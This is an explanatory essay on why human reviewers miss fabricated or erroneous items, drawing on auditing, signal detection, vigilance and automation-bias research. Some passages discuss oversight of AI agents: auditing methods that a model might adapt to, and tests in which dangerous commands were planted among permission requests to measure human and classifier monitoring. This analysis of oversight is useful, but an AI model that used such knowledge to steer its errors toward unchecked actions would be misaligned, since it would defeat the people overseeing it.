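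None of these methods finds what an author has left out. The PCAOB warns that an auditor cannot discover missing debts by sampling the recorded ones, and suggests looking at later payments for bills that should have been in the accounts. Likewise, someone who samples the citations in a legal brief will never find the contrary decision the lawyer chose not to mention.

### When the author can foresee the check

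A fabricator who knows how the reviewer selects items can avoid her checks. If auditors examine every payment above €50,000, he can split a false payment of €200,000 into five of €40,000. Even honest staff may behave differently when watched, which is one reason the PCAOB regards observing a procedure as limited evidence of how people normally carry it out.

Random selection protects against this if the reviewer draws her sample after the author has finished. He may know that she will check 30 of the 1,000 payments, but a false one has the same 3% chance of being checked wherever he puts it. If some items are less likely to be checked than others, he will use the safest one that suits his purpose, so the reviewer can count on only that item's chance of being checked. A 3% risk may not deter someone who needs to lie only once, but someone who puts one false item in each of 50 such ledgers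 has a 78% chance of being caught at least once.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) develops a method for choosing which of an AI system's decisions to review, using a confidence score for each. It tries to review as few as possible while limiting the errors that get through. Its guarantee holds even if the system's errors adapt to which earlier decisions the auditor reviewed, which is useful if a model might learn which decisions are likely to be reviewed. However, the method counts every error in a reviewed decision as caught, so it assumes that d is 1.

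An author who can foresee the type of check may be able to reduce d, the chance that a check on a false item detects it, to zero, and then no number of such checks will help. The formula assumes that a failed check failed by chance and that another might succeed, but another request to Wirecard's trustee would only have produced another false letter.

### How much does a second reader add?

In the BMJ's training trial, reviewers found an average of about 28.7% of the major errors in the first paper. If three such reviewers missed errors independently, all three would miss a given error with probability 0.713³, or about 36%. Together they would therefore find about 64% of the errors.

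Now suppose that half of the errors are invisible to all three reviewers, perhaps because exposing them takes a source check that none of them makes. Each reviewer still finds 28.7% of all errors, which is 57.4% of the visible ones. Together they find 92% of the visible errors, or 46% of the total. More reviewers like them could never raise that total above 50%. An editor who knew only how well each reviewer did alone could not tell these two situations apart.

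The study in which three scientists searched the same trial reports gives an idea of how much real readers overlap in what they find. Nearly as many discrepancies were found by all three readers as by exactly two. If the readers had been independent, exactly two would have found the same discrepancy much more often than all three, even if some readers were more skilled than others. Some discrepancies must therefore have been much easier to see than others, so the readers probably also missed more than a calculation based on independence would suggest. The extra readers were still well worth having, because the three together found about 93% of the known discrepancies, twice as many as one reader found on average.

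AI reviewers' judgments overlap too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that a second or third AI reviewer often added little to the first when reviewing papers in the Nature family of journals. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.33 between the errors of pairs of AI reviewers.

A second reader is more useful if she redoes the work instead of reading the first person's version. *VADE* (2026) compares the two approaches on analyses that professionals might produce. Normally, a second worker derived the answer from the evidence without seeing the original analysis. The researchers then replaced this step with inspectors who had both the evidence and the analysis, to test whether they would find the same defects. The inspectors found 57% of them, partly found some others, and missed 32% entirely.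 They caught most numerical errors and cases of missing evidence, but missed 16 of 28 defects in which the analysis was consistent and the same evidence also supported a different reasonable answer.

The comparison favours redoing the work, since it includes only defects that the second worker had already found and omits any that only an inspector would have noticed. Even so, 29 of the 42 defects that the inspectors missed were serious enough to change the main conclusion when repaired. A reader who starts from someone else's coherent account has less reason to think of an alternative.

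Extra readers also raise more false alarms. If each of three reviewers independently flags 5% of true items, together they flag about 14%. Someone has to investigate those items, which takes time away from source checks.

### Proofs that a few random looks can check

Random checks are weak because an author can confine a falsehood to one place. Ordinary mathematical proofs have the same problem. Trick "proofs" that 1 = 2 contain one bad step among several good ones, and a reader who checks one of n steps at random has a 1/n chance of finding the error.

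In the early 1990s, computer scientists discovered that an author can rewrite any proof so that a spot check will probably expose an error. Arora and Safra's *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs* showed that a reader could verify a proof in a suitable format by looking at a tiny, randomly chosen part of it. Later work reduced that part to a fixed number of bits (ones and zeros), however long the proof. Researchers call this result the PCP theorem, after "probabilistically checkable proofs".

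The new format spreads every piece of information over the whole text. Suppose an author wants to record the numbers 3 and 5. She draws a straight line that has height 3 at position 1 and height 5 at position 2, then lists its height at 1,000 positions. If she changes the 5 to a 6, she gets a different line, and two different lines cross at most once. At least 999 of the 1,000 entries therefore change, so comparing the two lists at a random position will almost certainly reveal a difference. If she instead alters just one entry in the list, it no longer fits the line, and the correct value can be worked out from the other 999.

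Real constructions use more complicated curves, and the reader tests whether different parts of the proof agree. Moshkovitz explains in *The Tale of the PCP Theorem* that, in the new format, many statements support the same one. If the final claim is false, almost all of these links must fail, so the author cannot confine the errors to a small part of the proof.

The survey article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* describes a version in which a reader looks at only three bits and rejects a false claim almost half the time. Ten separate checks, or 30 bits, would expose it about 99.9% of the time. In terms of the first formula, p is close to one half for every false claim, and the author cannot lower it. However, early versions of these proofs were impractically long, and the later, much shorter ones required the reader to look at more bits.

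Ordinary reports have little of this redundancy. An author who invents one of 50 references does not have to change the other 49. Raw data have somewhat more of it, but a false spreadsheet will not necessarily fail most tests.

As Moshkovitz notes, the reader must also be sure that the author has committed to the text before the questions begin. With an ordinary document, the author can often change the story afterwards. When the other side in *Torres Campos* challenged the invented *Twigg* decision, Bonar supplied new citations and a date.

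Another obstacle is that the theorem applies to formal statements, and someone has to translate a report's claims into that form. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) points out that a proof-checking program can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what the author claimed. An AI model that keeps revising its translation until the program accepts it may end up proving a different claim.

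Most plausible fabrications also concern facts about the world that no set of axioms can settle, such as whether a bank holds some money or a court decided a case. *Sable* (2026) presents a related kind of proof for language models, which lets a verifier confirm that a model with particular weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) produced a particular output. Such a proof could establish that a certain model wrote the *Hobbs* citation, but someone would still have to look up the case.

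## How do limited attention and rare errors lower detection?

The formulas for spot checks use a fixed probability that a check exposes a false item. For human reviewers, that probability changes with working conditions, and psychologists have described three ways it falls. People detect less the longer they keep watch (the vigilance decrement). They often overlook something in plain view while concentrating on something else (inattentional blindness). And they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they know exactly what to look for (the prevalence effect). The evidence for the vigilance decrement is weaker than its fame suggests, at least for people who work at their own pace.

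### Does watching for longer lower detection?

During the Second World War, British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study the problem in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and he recommended limiting monitoring shifts to 30 minutes. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) call this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause.

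Nearly all the evidence on the vigilance decrement comes from experiments with nothing at stake. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of it in a medical database, only four of them from real workplaces. Radar operators' performance declined after 30 to 45 minutes in one of these, but 16 radar operators in another showed no decline. Baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour found as many simulated threats as colleagues who stopped after 20 minutes. Norwegian radiologists detected about 5% fewer cancers over their first 100 cases, but their false alarms fell by 19%.

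Taylor-Phillips and her colleagues then examined the work of 360 experts who read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. The share of cancers the experts found stayed level over as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, which took most of them more than two hours. Over those cases, their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Easier cases at the end of a session do not explain the drop in recalls, because in one arm of the trial two experts read the same women's mammograms in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on.

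These experts set their own pace and chose when to rest. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, but the hand of Mackworth's clock moved whether or not anyone was looking. Peer reviewers and lawyers can also read a manuscript or brief at their own pace, so long hours alone probably explain little of what they miss. Someone watching an AI agent's actions scroll past is in a position more like that of Mackworth's observers.

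### What do people miss while looking for something else?

*Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) describes the best-known demonstration of inattentional blindness, by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris. Viewers watch a video of two teams passing a ball and count one team's passes. Partway through, a person in a gorilla suit walks into the game, pounds her chest and leaves. Most viewers count reasonably well, but about half do not report the gorilla.

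In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer, and put a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, yet 20 of the 24 did not see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

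Researchers have also tested radiologists with unexpected findings they ought to report, such as a large breast mass, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. Radiologists have no reason to look for gorillas, and missing one harms nobody. Expertise offers only partial protection. None of the novices in Drew's study saw the gorilla, and skilled basketball players notice the one in the video more often than beginners do, according to *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*. But the same paper argues that expertise can also make people more likely to miss something unexpected.

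Wolfe and colleagues explain these misses by how little people can take in at a glance. The eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second. In a typical search display, some 17 items may be close enough to recognise, but people can identify at most 12 of them in that time. Their target determines which ones they identify, so a radiologist looking for small white nodules passes over a large dark gorilla. A vague target also makes detection harder. In one experiment, people searched photographs for particular objects, such as a certain shoe, and for any member of a category, such as any animal. They missed many more of the animals.

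Most of these experiments used pictures, but Wolfe and colleagues think overlooked typos have the same cause. That would help explain why BMJ reviewers did best on a specific fault, biased randomisation, and why the "Firstname Lastname" references got through review at NeurIPS. Reviewers looking for anything false in a paper have an even vaguer target than people looking for "any animal" in a picture.

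However, inattention can explain why reviewers miss an error only if they would have recognised it by paying attention. A lawyer can read the *Hobbs* citation closely, for example, and still see nothing wrong with it.

### Why do people miss rare targets?

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30%.

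Some laboratory misses happen because people respond too quickly. After many empty pictures in a row, they may press the "absent" key by habit, realise at once that they saw a target, and correct the mistake if the program lets them. A radiologist writing up a mammogram has more time to reconsider.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough to keep the share of cases with cancer at about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of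 the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not especially hard to see.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the share of cancers, but it is hard to think of another difference that would make radiologists miss more cancers when they believed the patients were real. Evans and colleagues could not have run a cleaner comparison, because radiologists in a clinic where half the women had cancer would have realized they were in an experiment.

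People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it rarely appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a mobile game about airport security in which 30 of the 78 forbidden items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. When they did appear, players found them 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. So a peer reviewer who finds faults in most manuscripts may still overlook an invented reference, because that kind of fault is rare.

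The effect is hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list many failed attempts in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Neither making people wait before they answered nor showing them which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at eliminated it. Filming them improved detection overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. In the paper's own experiments, adding pictures with planted targets helped, but mainly for finding targets that resembled the planted ones.

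The effect did disappear when people had to point to the item in each picture that looked most like a target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. It came back when another team also asked whether that item really was a target. Evidently, people could find a rare target but were unwilling to call it one.

### How rarity alone raises misses

That reluctance can be reasonable. In signal detection theory, a standard mathematical model of such decisions, a reviewer who only wants to make as few mistakes as possible should miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if her concentration is perfect.

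Suppose each item gives her an impression x of how suspicious it looks. Among true items, x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among false items, the curve has the same shape but its mean is d′, pronounced "d prime". A larger d′ means she can tell the two apart more easily. She flags every item whose x is above a threshold λ. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then:

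false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(λ)

miss rate = Φ(λ − d′)

Let p again be the base rate. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, she makes the fewest errors by flagging an item whenever it is more likely to be false than true:

p · exp(−(x − d′)²/2) > (1 − p) · exp(−x²/2)

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the threshold:

λ = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

Let d′ = 2. If half of the items are false, the logarithm is zero and λ = 1, so she misses Φ(1 − 2) = Φ(−1), or 16% of the false items. If only 1% are false, and her eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same, λ = 1 + ln(99)/2 = 3.30 and she misses Φ(1.30), or 90% of them.

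The stricter threshold produces fewer total errors because true items far outnumber false ones. Among 10,000 items, 100 of them false, a threshold of 1 would produce 16 misses and about 1,570 false alarms, while the threshold of 3.30 produces 90 misses and five false alarms. Someone who never flagged anything would make 100 errors, only five more than with the stricter threshold.

The table shows how the miss rate depends on d′ if the reviewer always uses the threshold that minimises total errors.

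| d′ | Half of the items false | 1% of the items false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 16% | 90% |
| 4 | 2% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 1.3% |

Rarity lowers detection most when the check is weak. Reading alone barely distinguishes a plausible fabrication from a genuine claim (its d′ is close to zero), so when fabrications are rare, a reader who wants to avoid mistakes will flag almost none of them. Looking up a citation in a complete database has a much higher d′, so a low base rate barely affects detection.

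People shift their thresholds much less than they would if they followed the formula. In the study by Evans and colleagues, the radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. In the clinic they also missed 30% of the cancers, and the two clinic error rates together imply a d′ of about 1.4. An observer with that sensitivity who minimised total errors would have missed more than 99% of the cancers.

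The radiologists had good reason not to behave like that observer, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary test. If a miss costs C times as much as a false alarm, the threshold becomes:

λ = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/(pC))/d′

With d′ = 2 and a base rate of 1%, raising C from 1 to 10 lowers the miss rate from 90% to 56%, and raising C to 99 brings the miss rate back to 16%, but false alarms increase. The clinic figures roughly fit a C of 80. In an experiment, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets paid more than when all targets paid the same, although rarity still mattered more than the reward (*Graded prioritisation of targets in search*).

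The same calculation gives a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the whole difference. The radiologists also seem to have been worse at telling healthy and cancerous cases apart in the clinic, perhaps because they stopped searching sooner. The estimate is rough because the clinic figures pool 14 readers.

Rarity can also increase false alarms, because in some tasks people widen their idea of a target as clear examples disappear. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) investigates whether feedback determines if rarity leads to more misses or more false alarms.

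### Approving what an AI agent does

People who supervise AI agents work through long sessions in which errors are rare, and they have their own task to think about. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on a user's computer. For most of its history, it asked permission before each of these actions unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

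Anthropic tested how attentively people approve permission requests by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a model that judges whether each action is safe, blocked 89% of the same commands.

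The decline within sessions looks like a vigilance decrement, but testers who saw the dangerous command later had also seen more harmless requests in a row. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of tiredness from that of a growing impression that dangerous commands never come. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, may have lowered the detection rate from the start.

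The testers would have added little to the classifier. They caught only six of the 116 commands that it let through, which would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. They caught a larger share of the commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937), which suggests that the testers and the classifier tended to find the same commands difficult.

Anthropic published these results to justify letting the classifier replace most permission requests. The testers were also not risking their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. Data from real use also favor the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker than the experiment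 because users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Careful people might still do better than the classifier. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 risky actions Claude had attempted in real sessions at Anthropic. Anthropic conceded that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who actually checks every action. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

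### Is it a mistake to approve almost everything?

A 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions looked irreversible, and users presumably wanted many of those. The sample includes products other than Claude Code, but if Claude Code's permission requests are at all similar, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97% of them, as would someone who approved every request without reading it. An evaluator could distinguish these reviewers only by planting commands they should reject or by tracking what went wrong later.

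Careful reading may also not be worth the time. Suppose a developer needs 20 seconds to read each request to run a command properly, and one request in 10,000 is dangerous (the numbers are made up for illustration). She would spend about 56 hours reading for each dangerous command. That time would be well spent if the command would wipe a company's customer records, but not if it would only delete an afternoon's work. Careful reading is less worthwhile if she can't stay attentive for all 56 hours, and the experiment suggests most people can't.

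Users push back more when there is more to object to. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans come up less often and involve choices on which the user probably has an opinion. But many rejections are probably about preferences, so the figure does not show that users would notice a dangerous step in a sensible-looking plan.

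Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

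The argument against approving every action is convincing, but the interruptions are weak evidence that monitoring catches dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), and they can see those problems for themselves. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering.

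### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

When an agent interrupts the person running it less often, whoever reviews its output can end up with more work. Anthropic reports that business users who let the classifier handle approvals complete about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of changes that a colleague normally reviews before they enter a shared program. The difference may arise because the most productive teams adopted the classifier first. But if a team does produce 25% more changes and its reviewers have no more hours, each change gets 20% less of their time. Anthropic also reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, so many reviewers are likely to have less time for each change.

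Acceptance rates for agent-written code are as hard to interpret as those for permission requests. A 2025 study by Sarkar, cited by Anthropic, found that experienced developers are more likely to accept code written by agents. These developers may give clearer instructions and so get better code, recognise good code faster, or check less.

Unlike a legal brief or a list of references, code can be run, so automated tests catch many errors without anyone's attention. The errors that remain are rarer and look more like correct code, and people miss the largest share of errors under these conditions. Suppose a reviewer with d′ = 2 minimises her total mistakes, counting misses and false alarms equally. If tests and better models cut the share of items with errors from 5% to 0.5%, her miss rate rises from 68% to 95%, but the number of errors she misses falls from 341 to 48 in every 10,000 items.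 The code is safer overall, unless the remaining errors are also the most damaging ones.

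## Why does fluent text seem true, and does expertise protect against it?

A reviewer can pay full attention to a false claim and still believe it, partly because clear, well-organised text feels true. Psychologists call the ease of reading and understanding a text its processing fluency. In experiments, fluency alone makes only a small difference to what people believe. Professionals make much larger mistakes when a machine gives them wrong advice, and experience usually reduces those mistakes but doesn't eliminate them.

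### Ease as a sign of truth

*Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists many things that affect fluency, including the contrast between text and background, the font, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. Researchers can measure fluency by timing how quickly people read or recognise something, or by asking how easy it felt. More often, they change one of these features, keep the content the same and see whether people's judgments change.

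In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often. Text colour has nothing to do with geography, so legibility must have made the difference. But the effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

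Repetition has a larger effect. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies estimated the effect at 0.49 standard deviations. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) has since pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants.

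Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1 misses 16% of false items. If fluent writing makes every item seem 0.13 standard deviations less suspicious, she misses 19%, and if the shift is 0.49, she misses 31%. Her false alarm rate falls from 16% to 13% or 7%, because true items also seem less suspicious.

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and her colleagues had students read a set of statements, rate the truth of those statements and new ones, and then take a test of the same facts. Repetition raised the ratings even of falsehoods that the students could correct on the test. The students did not necessarily believe these falsehoods, since they may only have moved from "definitely false" to "probably false". But a reviewer with many claims to check may not look up one that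 seems only slightly doubtful.

Stories can have a similar effect. In an article that Brewminate republished, a psychologist describes testing people's knowledge two weeks before they read stories containing false facts. They were as likely to pick up a false fact when they had known the right answer as when they had not.

How people approach a claim when they first read it seems to matter more than how much they want to be right. *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) found that the illusory truth effect disappeared if people judged each statement's truth on first reading, provided they knew enough to judge it. Other experiments found a smaller effect when researchers warned people beforehand that some statements would be false. But *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect* found that a cue meant to motivate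 people made no difference.

How easy a statement is to process is often a good guide to whether it is true. Most statements people come across are true, and one that fits what they already know is both easier to process and more likely to be true. A plausible fabrication also fits what the reader expects, so it is easy to process even though it is false. Repetition may also have made the invented *Twigg* decision easier to process, and so more believable, since Torres's lawyer had seen it twice before she cited it.

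### Errors that readers could have corrected

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two". They know the Ark was Noah's but don't notice the wrong name, according to *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025). In early experiments, people who knew the right name still answered about half of such questions without objecting.

The leading explanation, set out in *The Moses illusion*, is that people check a question in two steps. They first compare it loosely with what they know, and inspect it carefully only if something doesn't seem to match. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water, so the question passes the first step. If the question names Nixon instead, people notice the error at once. The *Hobbs* citation would also pass a loose comparison.

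Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested whether experts do better in their own field. Graduate students in biology and history answered questions from both subjects and were told to watch for errors. One of the flawed questions was "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?" The students missed fewer errors in their own field than in the other one. But they still missed some, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined, so they can't simply have skipped over those words.

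These errors are harder to catch when they are rare, as are cancers and forbidden items in luggage. In *Memory and the Moses illusion*, Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) varied how many questions contained errors, and people noticed a larger share of the errors when there were more of them.

Expertise probably helps less with an invented source. A biologist who stops to think about the helium question can recall the right answer, but a disability lawyer doing the same with *Hobbs* can tell only that she has never heard of it, which is also true of most real cases.

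### The Dr Fox lecture

The "Dr Fox" lecture is the most famous demonstration that experts can mistake style for substance, but also one of the weakest. In 1973 the psychiatrist Donald Naftulin and two colleagues hired an actor to lecture as "Dr Myron L. Fox" on the application of mathematical game theory to medical education. They coached him to speak warmly and wittily while contradicting himself, inventing words and drawing conclusions that did not follow. Fifty-five educators, administrators and mental health professionals, in three groups, saw the lecture live or on film. Most of their answers to a questionnaire were favourable, and one person claimed to have read Dr Fox's publications.

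The audience were professionals, but not in game theory, so the lecture shows little about how experts judge work in their own field. Nobody saw the same actor give a lecture with sound content, so there was nothing to compare the ratings with. An impressive introduction had also given the audience a reason to trust him apart from his delivery. The questionnaire included questions such as whether he was interesting and used enough examples, and a listener could honestly answer yes to both without believing what he said.

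Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad tested this last point in 2014 by showing the original film to new groups of students. The students again rated the lecture highly, but when asked directly, they said they had not learned much from it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people enjoy a good performance than that a good performance makes them believe nonsense.

### When polish took effort

Readers also used to have a sound reason to trust polished work. A fluent, precise and correctly formatted document took time and skill to produce, so people who produced one were more likely to have done the rest of the work properly. Economists call this a costly signal. Michael Spence argued in 1973 that employers could infer something about an applicant from a degree even if the education taught nothing, as long as able people found the degree easier to earn. Precise details were convincing for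 a similar reason, since few people would have bothered to invent a docket number that ended in the right judge's initials.

Language models let people produce polished, detailed text with very little effort. Suppose half of all authors are careful, and that 80% of careful authors but only 20% of careless ones produce polished documents (the numbers are made up for illustration). A reader who sees a polished document can be 80% confident that its author was careful. Now suppose that everyone uses a language model, and 95% of careful authors and 90% of careless ones produce polished documents. The reader can then be only 51% confident, barely more than the 50% they would assume before seeing the document.

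This has already begun to happen in science. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* in 2025 that more complex writing was associated with better papers when authors wrote without a language model, but with worse papers when they used one.

The colour of the text never indicated whether Osorno was in Chile, but polish was reasonable to rely on until it stopped taking effort. If a reader infers reliability from polish, she should stop when she learns that a model can write a perfect-looking citation in a second. But if she is responding to a feeling of ease, she may know this and still find the citation convincing. Most reviewers probably do some of both, so telling them about language models should help, but only partly.

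### Professionals given wrong advice

Researchers have tested automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, most directly in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

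| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to grade the mammogram correctly. Even so, they graded more than half of those mammograms incorrectly. Some of these errors may not have been due to the AI, because the experiment did not compare assisted readings with unaided ones. The AI's suggestions were also wrong three times in ten, which is a high rate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the figures do not apply directly to practice, since the researchers made up the suggestions.

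A later experiment avoided two of these problems by using a real commercial system and having each radiologist read the same cases with and without it. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone, then again with the AI six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these alone but 39% with the AI.

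The readers also looked at those cancers slightly less often, at 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That 6% drop is unlikely to explain why they found only a little over half as many, so they probably saw many of the same signs and dismissed them.

False warnings did much less harm. Among healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked, the readers cleared 21% when working without the AI and 39% when using it. The AI also gave each mark a score, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it without the AI, but only two did with it. A mark also gives a reader something specific to examine, whereas nothing prompts the reader to look for a cancer that the AI has missed.

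That difference may help explain why experience gave complete protection in another study. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without an AI that sometimes marked one that was not there. On scans with these false marks, the inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. There were only three readers in each group, but the result makes sense because an expert who looks at a marked artery can see whether it bulges.

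Errors in written advice have misled physicians too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

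If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole difference came from the three flawed ones, which lowered scores by about 28 points on each of those cases. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, so the effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was probably larger. The training evidently did not make them immune, but because every physician had received it, the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

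Professionals do reject much bad advice in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases and overruled it in the rest. They did much better than the radiologists in either mammography experiment, perhaps because these clinicians could read the trace themselves and already knew that the machines made this mistake.

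### Longer answers and firmer arguments

The mammography experiments used grades and marks on an image, so fluent prose cannot have caused the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that confident, fluent language worsens automation bias. It calls this plausible but says the studies it covers did not test it directly. The closest test involved lay people.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The study scored how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones as the chance that they rated a random right answer higher than a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People who saw the models' normal explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, a d′ of only about 0.3. The models' internal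 probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about likely errors that did not reach the reader.

The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when the model gave no reasons. Yet they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

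Wording could also help. When a model wrote "I am not sure", people believed it less. When the researchers selected responses whose stated confidence matched the model's internal probability, people were considerably better at judging the answers. Steyvers thinks developers can train models to explain themselves in this way (UC Irvine, 2025). But most participants did not know the subjects well and were not allowed to look anything up, so the experiment shows how people judge answers when they have little but the text to go on, not how much an expert would gain from knowing the field.

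Showing physicians a model's reasoning has not reliably helped them either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, misleading answers often left physicians' diagnoses no better or made them worse. Showing the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect, though the estimate is extremely imprecise. The physicians also rated the misleading answers lower, so they had some sense that something was wrong.

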